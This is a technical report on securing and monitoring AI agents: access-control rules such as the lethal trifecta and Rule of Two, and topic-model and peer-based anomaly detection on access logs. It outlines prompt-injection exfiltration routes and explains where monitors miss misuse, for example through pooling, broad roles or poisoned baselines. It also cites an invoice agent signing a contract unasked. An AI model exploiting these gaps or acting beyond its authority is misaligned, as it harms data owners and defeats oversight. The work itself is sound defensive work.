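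Information can also cross the wall through a third company's file. One analyst reads Oil Company A's data and writes it into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid writing to one company's dataset while the writer can read another company's data, unless that data has been disguised so that nobody can identify the company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found this rule very restrictive because a person can get write access to only one object, and only early on. He proposed a version that adds new conflicts as information moves. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, Lin identified a major flaw in the original proof in 1989. The conflict classes also assume that if A competes with B and B competes with C, then A competes with C, which isn't always true.

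The wall would suit an AI agent that works for several clients. Brewer and Nash show that a class of five competing companies requires at least five analysts, and running five copies of an agent is much cheaper than hiring five people. An agent that keeps no memory can also start each session with a clean record, which a human analyst cannot do. But Brewer and Nash apply the wall to the human user, because otherwise one person could open two rivals' files through two different programs. Similarly, a wall around each sub-agent would achieve little if one user or parent agent received all the sub-agents' answers.

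### Separation of duties

Separation of duties limits what one person can do, unlike the Chinese Wall, which limits what they can learn. An organisation divides a risky transaction into steps and gives them to different people, so that fraud requires at least two of them to cooperate. For example, one clerk adds a supplier to the payment system and another approves payments. In the static version, no account holds both permissions. In the dynamic version, a person may hold both but can't use them on the same transaction, so the system has to check the transaction's history.

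Permissions can also specify which program a user may use to access data. Brewer and Nash discuss a rule from the Clark-Wilson model of commercial security that grants access by combination of user, program and object. Under this rule, a clerk might be able to change a supplier's address through one program but have no access to the same record through another. The equivalent for an agent is permission to use a particular tool on particular data for a particular user.

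OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same principle to a coding agent, which may propose a fix but can't merge or deploy it. A second agent could approve the fix, but the protection is weaker if both agents run on the same model and read the same text. One injected instruction could then mislead both, while two clerks rarely make the same mistake at the same time for the same reason.

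### Rules for agents

The best-known combination rule for agents comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data, because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email.

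Willison describes one GitHub connector that combined all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can write; read private code repositories; and create pull requests that exposed what it had found there. Vendors have usually fixed such holes by stopping the tool from sending data out. Users who assemble their own tools have no vendor to do this, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

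Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, since deleting a database counts even if no data leaves the company. An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions, or start a new session with an empty context window. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam containing hidden instructions. The developer could let it read email only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require approval before it sends anything to an untrusted recipient.

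Order matters here too, because the attack has to go from A to B to C. Meta would let an agent browse the internet and then open internal systems in the same session, provided it loses the ability to communicate before it switches. The support agent from the payroll example has all three properties if its tickets can contain text from outsiders, so the rule would require supervision even in sessions where it never opens a payslip.

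Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user accepts a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. It is poorly suited to background agents because nobody is present to approve their actions.

OpenAI takes a less rigid approach and advises companies to review each capability both alone and in combination. It gives two dangerous pairs (sensitive data with external sending, and a command shell with unrestricted network access) and recommends testing combinations as a standard part of security work. One of its examples would be hard to put in any list. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

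### What fixed rules and statistics miss

A fixed rule can detect a dangerous combination even when it is common. For example, an email assistant may read strangers' messages, search the user's inbox and send replies. If each of these happens in 95% of sessions and all three happen together in 90%, the lift for the triple is 0.90 / 0.95³, or about 1.05. A lift this close to 1 is not unusual, even though the assistant has the whole lethal trifecta. A rule also works on an agent's first day, before there is a baseline, and can block the last step instead of reporting it afterwards.

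Rules are less useful when the same action is right in one task and wrong in another. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that fixed policies will allow too much in some contexts and too little in others. Their system, Conseca, has a language model write a policy for each task from information that an attacker can't alter, and ordinary code then enforces it. They compared it with two fixed policies on 20 office tasks, averaging over five trials:

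| Policy | Tasks completed | Inappropriate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive: nothing that changes the system | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security test used an email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is preliminary because the tasks were invented and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now several generations old. Both fixed policies were crude and neither restricted combinations, so the test can't show how Conseca compares with a policy that does, such as the Rule of Two.

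Statistics can detect pairs that nobody listed. For example, the support agent might have permission to read parking allocations and the night-shift rota. Each seems harmless, but together they reveal where a particular employee will be walking alone after midnight. If agents use each resource often but almost never use both in one session, the pair will have a low lift.

Rules also depend on people classifying every tool correctly. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. A rule about external communication won't cover this if the operator hasn't labelled the image tool as a form of it. Even without that label, a monitor that counts pairs of accesses can detect that agents hardly ever load images after reading payroll records.

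Before enforcing a rule, an operator can use old logs to estimate how many sessions it would interrupt. In the example, a rule against combining payroll reads with external emails would have interrupted three sessions out of 10,000. Requiring approval whenever the email assistant used all three capabilities would have interrupted nine sessions in ten.

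## Topic models of access logs

A log of 200 resources has too many combinations to count, but most sessions involve only one or two kinds of work. A support agent, for example, uses roughly the same few resources each time it answers a question about pay, and a different few each time it arranges a repair. A topic model is a statistical model that finds such groups without anybody listing them first, then describes each session by the share of each group in it. A monitor can use these shares to look for sessions that mix kinds of work that other sessions don't combine. This takes far less data than counting every pair and triple of resources.

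The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003 for collections of text. "Latent" means that nobody observes the topics directly, and the Dirichlet is the probability distribution from which the model draws each document's mix of topics. To apply LDA to an access log, an analyst treats each session as a document and each access as a word. Each word can name a tool, a file or a category such as "payroll record", and the vocabulary is the list of all distinct words.

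*Analyzing the digital customer journey* applies this translation to customers' sessions in a digital health service. In one session, a customer booked a doctor's appointment, and LDA gave the appointments topic a share of 0.98. In another, the customer also looked at laboratory results, and the shares were 0.39 for appointments and 0.6 for results. Mixed sessions like the second are relevant to security monitoring, although this customer had done nothing wrong.

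### The generative story

LDA assumes that a simple random process produced every session. Heard, Palla and Skoularidou, in *Topic modelling of authentication events in an enterprise computer network*, set out the process for login records, and it is the same for an agent's session:

1. Choose the number of accesses, *N*, from a Poisson distribution.
2. Choose a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution. θ lists the share of each topic, and the shares add up to 1.
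3. For each of the *N* accesses, choose a topic at random according to θ, then choose an access at random according to that topic's own distribution, φ.

An agent doesn't work like this, of course. The story is useful because it gives every access a probability:

P(access *w*) = θ₁ × φ₁(*w*) + θ₂ × φ₂(*w*) + … + θ_K × φ_K(*w*)

*K* is the number of topics. The Dirichlet parameter α controls how mixed the sessions are. Most sessions consist almost entirely of one topic when α is well below 1, and most contain some of every topic when it is well above 1.

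During training, the software has only the accesses and searches for the topics and mixtures that make the whole log most probable. It usually starts from a random guess, assigns each access to the topics most likely to have produced it, re-estimates the topics from those assignments, and repeats. Accesses that often occur in the same sessions end up in the same topic, because the model can then represent each session with only a few topics.

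The model gives each topic a distribution over accesses and each session a distribution over topics. With 200 resources and 20 topics, the distributions over accesses contain 20 × 199 = 3,980 independent probabilities, far fewer than the number of possible resource triples.

### What a topic looks like

Suppose the company trains a model with three topics on its agents' sessions, and the vocabulary has only six accesses. The topics might be:

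| Access | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search the help articles | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Email an outside address | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Read a payroll record | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Calculate pay | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Read source code | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The model supplies only the numbers, so a person has to read the columns and name the topics, here support, payroll and code. *Topic modeling of maintenance logs for linac failure modes and trends identification* applies LDA to repair notes for radiotherapy machines. The most probable words in a topic often indicate a type of failure, but someone who knows the machines has to recognise it.

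A topic is also looser than a category, because one access can belong to several topics. Reading a ticket has a substantial probability in all three columns because every kind of work begins with a ticket, so it does little to distinguish the topics. As an extreme example, more than 85% of users in Heard and colleagues' login data logged in to one particular computer, so a login there helps little in identifying who was active. Another 1,487 computers had a single user each, and a login to one of those is almost enough to identify the user.

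### The mixture of a new session

When a new session arrives, the monitor keeps the topics fixed and estimates only the session's mixture. Take a session with two ticket reads, two searches of the help articles, two emails to outside addresses and four payroll reads. In a simplified version of the calculation, the monitor begins with equal shares for all three topics and divides each access among them. The support topic's part of one outside email is

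0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.89

The payroll topic's part of one payroll read is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97. The monitor adds up the parts for each topic, adds a small constant (here 0.2, serving as α) and divides by the total to get the shares. After one round, the shares are 0.45 for support, 0.46 for payroll and 0.09 for code. In the next round, the monitor weights each topic by its new share, so the code topic, which explains none of the accesses well, shrinks further. After several rounds, the shares settle at 0.50 for support, 0.48 for payroll and 0.02 for code.

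Ordinary sessions get very different topic shares. One with three ticket reads, four help searches and three outside emails settles at (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). One with a ticket read, seven payroll reads and two pay calculations settles at (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). The constant keeps every share above zero, so the code topic gets 2% even in a session without any source code.

The estimated shares are poor for short sessions, because three accesses are compatible with many mixtures. Perusquía, Griffin and Villa (2020), in *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems*, list LDA among the Bayesian models that researchers have used successfully to detect anomalies, and value such models partly because they express uncertainty about estimates and predictions as probabilities. A monitor could use these probabilities to require stronger evidence before flagging a session with three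 accesses than one with thirty.

### Choosing the number of topics

LDA doesn't determine *K*, so someone has to choose it before training. One common approach is to train models with different values of *K* on most of the log and test them on sessions left out of the training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*w*))

The sum covers all *N* accesses in the test sessions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain of each access as if 20 accesses were equally likely. Lower perplexity is better, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the topics make sense to a person or separate the accesses a security team cares about.

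Many analysts choose the number of topics by judgement instead. For *Dromedary camel's welfare*, a review of camel research, the researchers tried 5, 6 and 8 topics and agreed that the 5-topic model was the most suggestive. Each then named the topics independently before the group agreed on final labels. Stability is another criterion. *Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on health records, describes a study of dementia patients' notes in which Wang and colleagues generated 250 topics and found 224 of them stable. Experts sorted these into 72 categories, which suggests that many of the topics were near-duplicates.

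Heard and colleagues warn that underestimating the number of topics is more of a problem than overestimating it. Their small experiment used data from three users and gave identical results when they allowed for four. In the payroll example, a model with *K* = 2 might merge support and payroll into one topic for office work and keep code as the other. The mixed session would then be about (0.98, 0.02), the same as every ordinary support or payroll session, and no later calculation could recover the difference. With too many topics, the model might split routine payroll work in two, so that ordinary sessions look mixed.

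An operator who wants to detect misuse can test values of *K* more directly. It can join pieces of real sessions, such as half of a payroll session and half of a support session, and choose the *K* that best separates these artificial sessions from real ones.

### Distances between mixtures

To identify anomalous mixtures, the monitor needs a second step after LDA that compares a session's mixture with those of earlier sessions. LDA's Dirichlet distribution can represent how mixed sessions tend to be, but not that the support topic often appears with code and hardly ever with payroll.

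The obvious comparison is with the average, and it fails badly here. Suppose half of the company's sessions lie near (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and the other half near (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). The average is the midpoint of the two groups, (0.485, 0.495, 0.02). The mixed session at (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) is very close to it:

√((0.50 − 0.485)² + (0.48 − 0.495)²) = 0.02

An ordinary support session is 0.66 from the same midpoint. A monitor that scored anomalies by distance from the average would therefore rate the one odd session as the most normal in the log and all the normal ones as highly anomalous.

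Comparison with neighbours gets this right. The nearest normal sessions to the mixed one are in the support group, at a distance of

√((0.50 − 0.95)² + (0.48 − 0.03)²) = 0.64

The payroll group is slightly further away, at 0.68. An ordinary session, by contrast, has hundreds of others very close to it. The *k*-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN) uses these distances to compute an anomaly score, which is the new session's average distance to the *k* closest earlier sessions, or its distance to the furthest of them. With *k* = 5, ordinary sessions would score close to zero and the mixed session about 0.64.

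The choice of *k* matters when the same odd session has happened before. If an attack produced five mixed sessions last month and they entered the baseline unnoticed, a sixth would have them as its nearest neighbours and score almost zero. A larger *k* prevents this but also flags rare legitimate work. With *k* = 20, an audit that the company runs eight times a year would trigger an alert every time, since there would never be 20 similar sessions.

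Straight-line distance isn't the only choice. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares,

H(*p*, *q*) = √(½ × Σ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

and so gives more weight to a topic that rises from almost nothing. Take a support session in which code makes up 10% instead of 2%, at (0.87, 0.03, 0.10). Its straight-line distance from the ordinary support session is about 18% of the mixed session's. Its Hellinger distance is about 31% of the mixed session's. This would suit a company that worries about small amounts of access to something new. It would also produce more alerts about harmless curiosities, including some that come only from the noise in short sessions.

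### Pooling hides the mix

Some designs treat each user as a document and all the file types that user opened as its words. This makes the documents longer and the estimates steadier. But if an agent legitimately does two kinds of work, pooling all its accesses hides whether it mixed the two in a single task, which is the kind of combination the monitor is meant to detect.

If the monitor pools each agent's sessions into one document, an agent that handles 50 support sessions and 50 payroll sessions of equal length, and never mixes the two, has a mixture close to (0.485, 0.495, 0.02). A second agent reads payroll records and emails outside addresses in every one of its 100 sessions, and its mixture is (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) both in each session and when pooled. The two agents' pooled mixtures are 0.02 apart, so the neighbour comparison that worked for sessions flags neither agent. If the first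 agent started mixing the two kinds of work in ten of its sessions, its pooled mixture would move by only about 0.002.

Pooling can also make the topics less distinct. LDA separates payroll from support because some documents contain mostly one and some mostly the other. If a company runs five hundred copies of an agent and each copy does both in equal amounts, every pooled document has nearly the same contents, and LDA has little basis for separating payroll reads and outside emails into different topics.

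### Random topic access in a hospital

The best-known test of this approach on access logs comes from a hospital, where thousands of employees need broad access to patients' records. *Modeling and detecting anomalous topic access* (Gupta, Hanson and colleagues, 2013) starts from a weakness in earlier research on insider threats, much of which assumed that an illegitimate user opens records at random ("random object access"). Such a user is fairly easy to recognise, because real employees' accesses follow the hospital's workflow, while records picked at random have nothing in common.

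A more realistic intruder makes accesses that may be illegitimate but concentrate on common themes, a pattern Gupta and colleagues call random topic access. An employee who looks up cancer patients out of curiosity, for example, opens records that closely resemble one another. A test for randomness may miss these accesses, so the monitor also has to check whether the theme, or mix of themes, suits the employee's job. Prompt injection could produce the same pattern in an agent. If an injected instruction tells the agent to collect everything about payroll, its accesses will be closely related to one another but unrelated to the ticket it was assigned.

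Their detector, random topic access detection, uses LDA to reduce accesses to topic features and k-NN to find users whose features lie far from everyone else's. The method is unsupervised, so it needs no examples of known misuse. Gupta (2013) reports in *Modeling and detecting anomalous topic access in EMR audit logs*, the thesis behind the paper, that the data from Northwestern Memorial Hospital covered more than 5 million accesses by 8,000 users to the records of 14,000 patients over four months. That is about 625 accesses per user. A table of which patients' records each user had opened would have 14,000 columns, most of them empty, and k-NN would find hardly any overlap even between colleagues. Topics allow a comparison between two nurses who have treated similar patients but never the same one.

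The test used several types of random user as simulated attackers. A Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to picture these types. With a small α, it produces a user who concentrates on one randomly chosen topic. With α = 1, every mixture of topics is equally likely. With a large α, the user takes a nearly equal share of each topic, which in the three-topic example is near (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), far from both normal groups. The small-α user may land almost exactly on a normal group, where k-NN over the whole company finds plenty of neighbours. For example, a support agent that suddenly reads only source code looks like a coding agent, and only a comparison with other support agents would reveal it.

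The thesis reports "varying degrees of success", depending on the user's role and the assumed characteristics of the attacker. Detection was strong for roles that a few topics describe and weaker for more "topic-agnostic" users, whose work spanned many topics. This is mostly because members of a specialised role occupy a small region of the space of topic mixtures, so a random mixture probably falls outside it. When a role's members are scattered throughout the space, a random mixture has neighbours wherever it lands.

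The study used a large, real access log, so it is good evidence that topic features carry information about people's roles. It is weaker evidence about theft, because the attackers' behavior was based on the researchers' assumptions. The detector also looks for anomalous users, but it would need to look within a session to catch a payroll read combined with an outside email. If it were applied to agents unchanged, it would run into the pooling problem.

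### A user's own history and peers

*Topic Grids for Homogeneous Data Visualization* (Su, Vaughn and Huynh, 2016) describes a system that engineers at the chip company Qualcomm built to apply topics to single accesses. The system treats the path, content and other details of one log entry as a document. The engineers generated 64 topics from a benchmark period of repository access logs, in a space of more than 19,000 dimensions. The system compares the topics of a new access with those of the same user's earlier accesses to calculate a "self risk", and with those of the user's peers to calculate a "peer risk". Analysts see the results as an 8-by-8 grid with one cell per topic, and can click a cell to read the accesses behind it.

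A companion paper, *Large Scale Behavioral Analytics via Topical Interaction* (2016), describes a setting where terabytes of network logs arrive every day. The topic model trains on six months of data so that it covers enough content. The risk of an access is the difference between its topics and the benchmark profile of the user or machine.

This would catch a support agent that opens source code for the first time. It would not catch the payroll combination if the agent has done both kinds of work before, because the payroll read matches one part of its profile and the email matches another. To detect the combination, an operator would have to compare whole sessions with earlier ones, while still comparing the agent separately with its own history and with its peers. Su and colleagues report performance figures only for the display, not for how often the system found real misuse or raised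 false alarms. In their test, arranging randomly generated topics in an 8-by-8 grid broke 13% to 18% of the left-right and up-down relations between them.

### Users as topics

Heard and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement to find out how many people are behind a stream of logins. They treat each day as a document, each destination computer as a word and each user as a topic. A user's topic is the set of computers that person tends to log in to.

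The data come from Los Alamos National Laboratory and cover 58 days, with about 337 million login events by 12,093 users on 15,417 computers. The pilot study uses two weeks of logins from each of three users who never logged in at weekends, a sign of human activity. This gave 27 user-days and 42 computers. The researchers removed the names and trained LDA with three topics. The 27 user-days formed three clusters of nine, one for each user.

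Then they merged four further days of logins by two of the users. LDA correctly identified the new documents as mixtures of those two people and placed them roughly on a straight line between the two users' clusters. One document landed on a single user's cluster, and the researchers then found that the other user had been absent that day. LDA's estimates of the proportions were less accurate.

The result matters for agents because several of them may share one account. If the payroll service records only the account's key, its log merges their work in the same way, and modeling users as topics could in principle separate it again or reveal that someone new is using the key. However, the result comes from only three users. In early trials with more users, the topics became harder to detect, and Heard and colleagues suspect that the model would need more days of data. Copies of the same agent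 would be even harder to separate because they use the same resources for the same purposes. Heard and colleagues left anomaly detection for later work. They expect that once the model has separated the users, it can predict each next login more precisely, making unusual logins easier to notice.

### Discovering an anomalous topic

Anomalous topic discovery looks for new topics, whereas the methods so far look for unusual mixtures of familiar ones. For example, an attacker might hide the same instruction in thirty tickets, causing the agent to look up parking allocations and the night-shift rota alongside its ordinary work in each of the thirty sessions. Two extra accesses barely change a session's mixture of topics, so no single session stands out.

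The monitor first learns the normal topics from the logs of a trusted period. It then searches each new batch of sessions for a group that one additional topic would explain much better than the old topics do. An extra topic always improves the fit a little, so the monitor compares the improvement with what harmless batches of the same size produce. If the improvement is much larger, it reports the group of sessions and the few accesses that define the new topic.

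Focusing on those few accesses is the method's advantage over a general distance measure. If only 2 of 200 resources behave oddly, ordinary variation in the other 198 hides the change in a comparison across all 200. The method resembles the search for shared causes among anomalous records that Das, Schneider and Neill proposed, except that it needs no anomalous records to start from. It can run only after a batch has accumulated, so it is better for explaining a campaign than for stopping the first theft. A new topic can also have a harmless cause. For example, if the company launches a parking scheme for night workers, the same two accesses start to appear together.

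### Volume, order and mixed work

Topic shares depend on volume, so the original payroll theft looks almost normal. That session contained one ticket read, forty payroll reads and one outside email. With the three topics above, its mixture is about 98.5% payroll, only 0.03 from an ordinary payroll session. The email that made the session dangerous barely affects the mixture. If the monitor counts each kind of access once per session, the mixture becomes about 50% support and 44% payroll, far from both normal groups. The monitor then needs a separate feature for the number of payslips.

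LDA, like lift, ignores order, so a session's topic mixture is the same whether the agent opened the payslip before or after it sent the email. *Analyzing the digital customer journey* uses LDA alongside Markov models, which track order. A monitor could apply Markov models to the sessions that LDA flags.

Topic-model alerts are harder to interpret than alerts based on pair counts. An alert based on lift shows which two accesses seldom occur together, whereas a topic alert gives the session's mix of topics, such as half topic 1 and half topic 2. An analyst can interpret that mix only if the topics have good labels that still apply after retraining, which may renumber topic 1 as topic 7 or split it in two. Listing the accesses that contributed most to each topic's share makes the alert easier to interpret.

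Broad roles remain the most serious problem, as the hospital study found. Suppose the company also has a general assistant that helps with whatever employees ask, and its harmless sessions include mixtures such as (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.55, 0.43, 0.02). The suspicious session at (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) now has its nearest neighbour 0.07 away instead of 0.64. With enough such harmless sessions in the baseline, the suspicious session's anomaly score falls below any threshold the company could tolerate.

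Medical prescriptions, where patients often have several conditions at once, give some idea of how many false alarms this can cause. *A Multiview Model for Detecting the Inappropriate Use of Prescription Medication* used an LDA-based detector with 45 topics on data from almost 45 million prescriptions. The detector found 81.8% of the inappropriate prescriptions, but its specificity was 47.4%, so it also flagged more than half of the appropriate ones. Speed was not a problem, since generating the topics took 3.5 hours and checking for an anomaly took seconds. Prescriptions differ too much from tool calls for the error rates to carry over, but a security team that received alerts for half of all harmless sessions would soon start ignoring the alerts.

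### Topic models on AI agents' logs

No published study appears to have tested a topic model as an anomaly detector on AI agents' access logs. The hospital and Los Alamos results come from human users' accounts, and the repository system at Qualcomm also profiled users.

The nearest case is *TravelAgent* (2024), in which a language-model agent navigates simulated streets and buildings. The paper applied LDA to the agent's observations and plans and found five themes: navigation, visibility, movement, obstacles and the urban environment. Terms about urban features and navigation dominated. This shows that LDA can summarise what an agent writes about its surroundings. However, the data were the agent's own text and the aim was to understand its reasoning, so the experiment did not involve permissions or misuse.

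*FileGram* (2026) finds themes in file-system activity without LDA. A language model divides each trace into two to five episodes, such as surveying documents and then drafting a report, and summarises each one. Another model converts the summaries into lists of 1,024 numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. FileGram is meant to personalise agents, but its episodes keep their order, which would be useful for monitoring. A payroll lookup followed by a message to a repair firm would remain two distinct steps instead of becoming a 50–48 mixture. The method also adds a risk, because the language model that divides the trace reads text from the log. An attacker who can put a file name or an email into the log can try to inject instructions into that model as well.

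Topic models may work better on some agents than on hospital staff. An agent that only answers payroll questions has the kind of narrow role for which Gupta and colleagues found strong performance, while a general-purpose assistant is closer to their topic-agnostic users. Agents also retry failed calls, sometimes dozens of times, and each retry counts as another word in the document. A useful experiment would compare narrow and broad agents on the same tools. It would plant sessions that combine two legitimate tasks for a bad reason, and the harmless sessions would include genuine requests for the same combination.

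## Comparing an agent with its own history, its role and its peers

Suppose support agent 7 has emailed payslips to an outside address in one in twenty of its sessions since its first day. Another such session looks ordinary against its own history, but the other support agents combine payroll reads with external emails in only 3 of every 10,000 sessions, so agent 7 does this more than 160 times as often as its peers.

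A monitor can compare an agent with its own history, its role and its peers. Role and peer baselines may draw on the same agents, but they cover different periods. A role baseline usually covers every agent that has held the job over a long time, while a peer baseline covers what the group is doing now, for example this week. When tax forms are due, every support agent reads more payroll records than usual. Each agent then departs from its own history and the role's long-run average but still matches its peers, so the peer comparison can prevent hundreds of false alarms.

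| Baseline | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | A stolen key, or a sudden change in one agent | Misuse that began on the first day or grew slowly |
| Role | An agent that has never behaved as its job requires | Misuse that fits the job, especially if the job is broad |
| Peers | One agent that behaves differently from the rest of its group | A fault that the whole group shares |

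### Profiles of employees

Researchers built profiles of this kind for employees long before companies had AI agents. *Caught in the Act of an Insider Attack* (Legg, Buckley and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that builds profiles of users and roles and measures how far a person's activities depart from them. Analysts accept or reject its alerts, and the system adjusts its model accordingly, which Legg and colleagues say can significantly reduce false positives. But an analyst who wrongly rejects an alert about agent 7 would teach the system that that agent's emails are acceptable.

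Bertrand, Desharnais and Tawbi (2022), in *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, relied on each person's own history. They first used Word2Vec, a method that gives similar lists of numbers to items that occur in similar surroundings, to turn activities such as opening a file or sending an email into numbers. Adding up these numbers produced a summary of each day. They then fitted a separate mixture model to each employee's days:

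P(day) = φ₁ × N₁(day) + … + φ_K × N_K(day)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution around one typical kind of day, and φ is the share of days of that kind. An employee might have email-heavy days and file-heavy days. A day that resembles neither has a low probability, so the detector flags it.

The method chooses *K* separately for each employee. It found 88% of the days with malicious activity and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. With *K* fixed at 1, 3 or 5 for everyone, it found 78% to 79% and flagged 7.3% to 9.0%. Bertrand and colleagues warn that too many components can give the anomalies a cluster of their own, which makes them look normal. This could hide Agent 7's anomalies, since one session in twenty may be enough to form a cluster.

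In one run, the detector flagged 863 malicious days and 22,960 harmless ones, so fewer than 4 in 100 alerts were correct. A company of 1,000 people would have had about 46 false alarms a day. The detector used only the type and order of activities, so opening a payslip would look the same as opening a list of public holidays.

### The CERT dataset

Those results come from version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, the most widely used synthetic benchmark for insider-threat detection. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData developed the dataset with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies from 2013 to 2025 that applied machine learning to it. They attribute the popularity of synthetic data to the scarcity of real logs, which companies withhold to protect privacy or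 trade secrets.

Version 4.2 of the dataset simulates 1,000 employees over 502 days. Its 32.8 million events cover logins, emails, file accesses, website visits and USB devices. The dataset's makers inserted malicious activity by 70 users, which makes up 0.03% of the records. Researchers therefore know which records are malicious and can count how many a detector missed, which is rarely possible with a real company's log.

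The weak point of the CERT dataset is its harmless records, which its makers generated by random sampling under probabilistic assumptions. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's insider-threat detector, argues that real employees are far more diverse and unpredictable, so a detector may produce many more false alarms in a large company than on CERT. Baselines built from a person's own history probably benefit most from the artificial regularity, because they depend on steady habits. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer), which introduced the approach, itself discusses the limitations of synthetic data.

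Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025) describes one attempted replacement, Chimera, in which language-model agents play honest and malicious employees. Chimera's logs might be richer than CERT's, but they record agents imitating office workers, so they don't show what is normal for an agent that answers payroll tickets.

### Learning peer groups from logs

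Companies often take peer groups from a staff directory and use the same groups for every kind of activity. In *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection*, Turcotte, Moore and colleagues instead infer these groups from behaviour, separately for each activity. Two people may run the same programs, for example, but log in to different computers.

Their method comes from recommender systems, which predict what a customer will buy from the purchases of similar customers. It gives each user *u* a short list of numbers θᵤ and each resource *i* a list βᵢ, and assumes that the number of uses follows a Poisson distribution with mean

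λ = θᵤ₁ × βᵢ₁ + θᵤ₂ × βᵢ₂ + …

The probability of at least one use is then 1 − exp(−λ). Suppose the first number roughly represents support work and the second payroll work. A support agent at (2.0, 0.1) and an email tool at (0.8, 0.02) give λ = 1.602 and a probability of 80%. The same agent and a payroll tool at (0.01, 1.5) give λ = 0.17 and a probability of 16%. The model can estimate this even if the agent has never used the payroll tool, because it learns from agents with similar habits.

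Turcotte and colleagues trained the model on a month of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory and tested it on another month, during which a red team attacked the network and is known to have compromised 91 accounts. The 100 users with the most anomalous logins included 25 of the compromised accounts, whereas 100 chosen at random from the 9,232 users in the login data would have included about one. A model of which programs people ran found only 4. Averaging the two scores gave worse results than using logins alone, with 22 compromised accounts in the top 100 instead of 25, and 2 in the top 10 instead of 4.

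The method combines the scores for how surprising each of a user's actions is into one score, using a formula that assumes they are independent. This catches a stolen account that visits several unlikely computers, but not the payroll combination, because each part of that combination is likely for a support agent. *Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization* extends the approach to several dimensions and reports improved detection of red-team activity at Los Alamos. For agents, the dimensions could be the agent, the tool and the category of data.

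Turcotte and colleagues excluded users who first appeared in the test month. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard, 2020) handles such users by adding known facts about people and computers, such as job title and location. Its model estimates, for instance, how often managers connect to machines in a research laboratory, and applies that rate to a new manager.

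The measure of success was the chance that the model ranked a connection that occurred above one that didn't, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The added facts raised this figure from 0.73 to 0.93 for the computers that new users logged in from, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for the computers they connected to, because a few popular machines accounted for most connections. Job title was the most useful fact about users. If the result carries over to agents, a declared role should help most where different jobs use different resources and the agent has no history.

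### Google's Facade

Google, which has more than 100,000 employees, has used Facade since 2018. The system scores individual accesses to documents and to tables in the company's databases, as well as individual requests to internal websites and services. It ignores what a document contains and whether the person viewed or shared it.

Facade represents a resource by the people who have used it before, giving more weight to frequent users. It represents a person mainly by the colleagues who attend the same meetings, review the same code, have the same manager or belong to the same cost centre. It also includes the person's job family and roughly how long they have worked at Google. For example, a chip design is represented by a weighted list of hardware engineers. An advertising analyst who opens it stands out because none of her colleagues resembles the people on that list.

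One neural network converts the description of the person into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the resource. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two lists, which is close to 0 for a good match and higher for a poor one.

Google had too few known attacks to train such a model in the usual way, so its engineers made artificial anomalies by shuffling real accesses. If Ana in payroll opened a salary file and Ben in hardware opened a chip design, the training data also include Ana with the chip design and Ben with the salary file. Training uses ten artificial pairs for every real one, and the networks learn to give the artificial pairs higher scores.

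Some shuffled pairs are perfectly reasonable, such as two members of one team exchanging files. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, these errors don't matter in the long run, and that the trained model ranks accesses by

P(person's context, resource) / (P(person's context) × P(resource))

This measure is also lift, but between a person and a resource rather than two accesses in a session. Neither a rarely used file nor a person with an unusual job is therefore suspicious in itself. Like Poisson factorisation, the method would miss the payroll combination if both accesses suit the agent's role.

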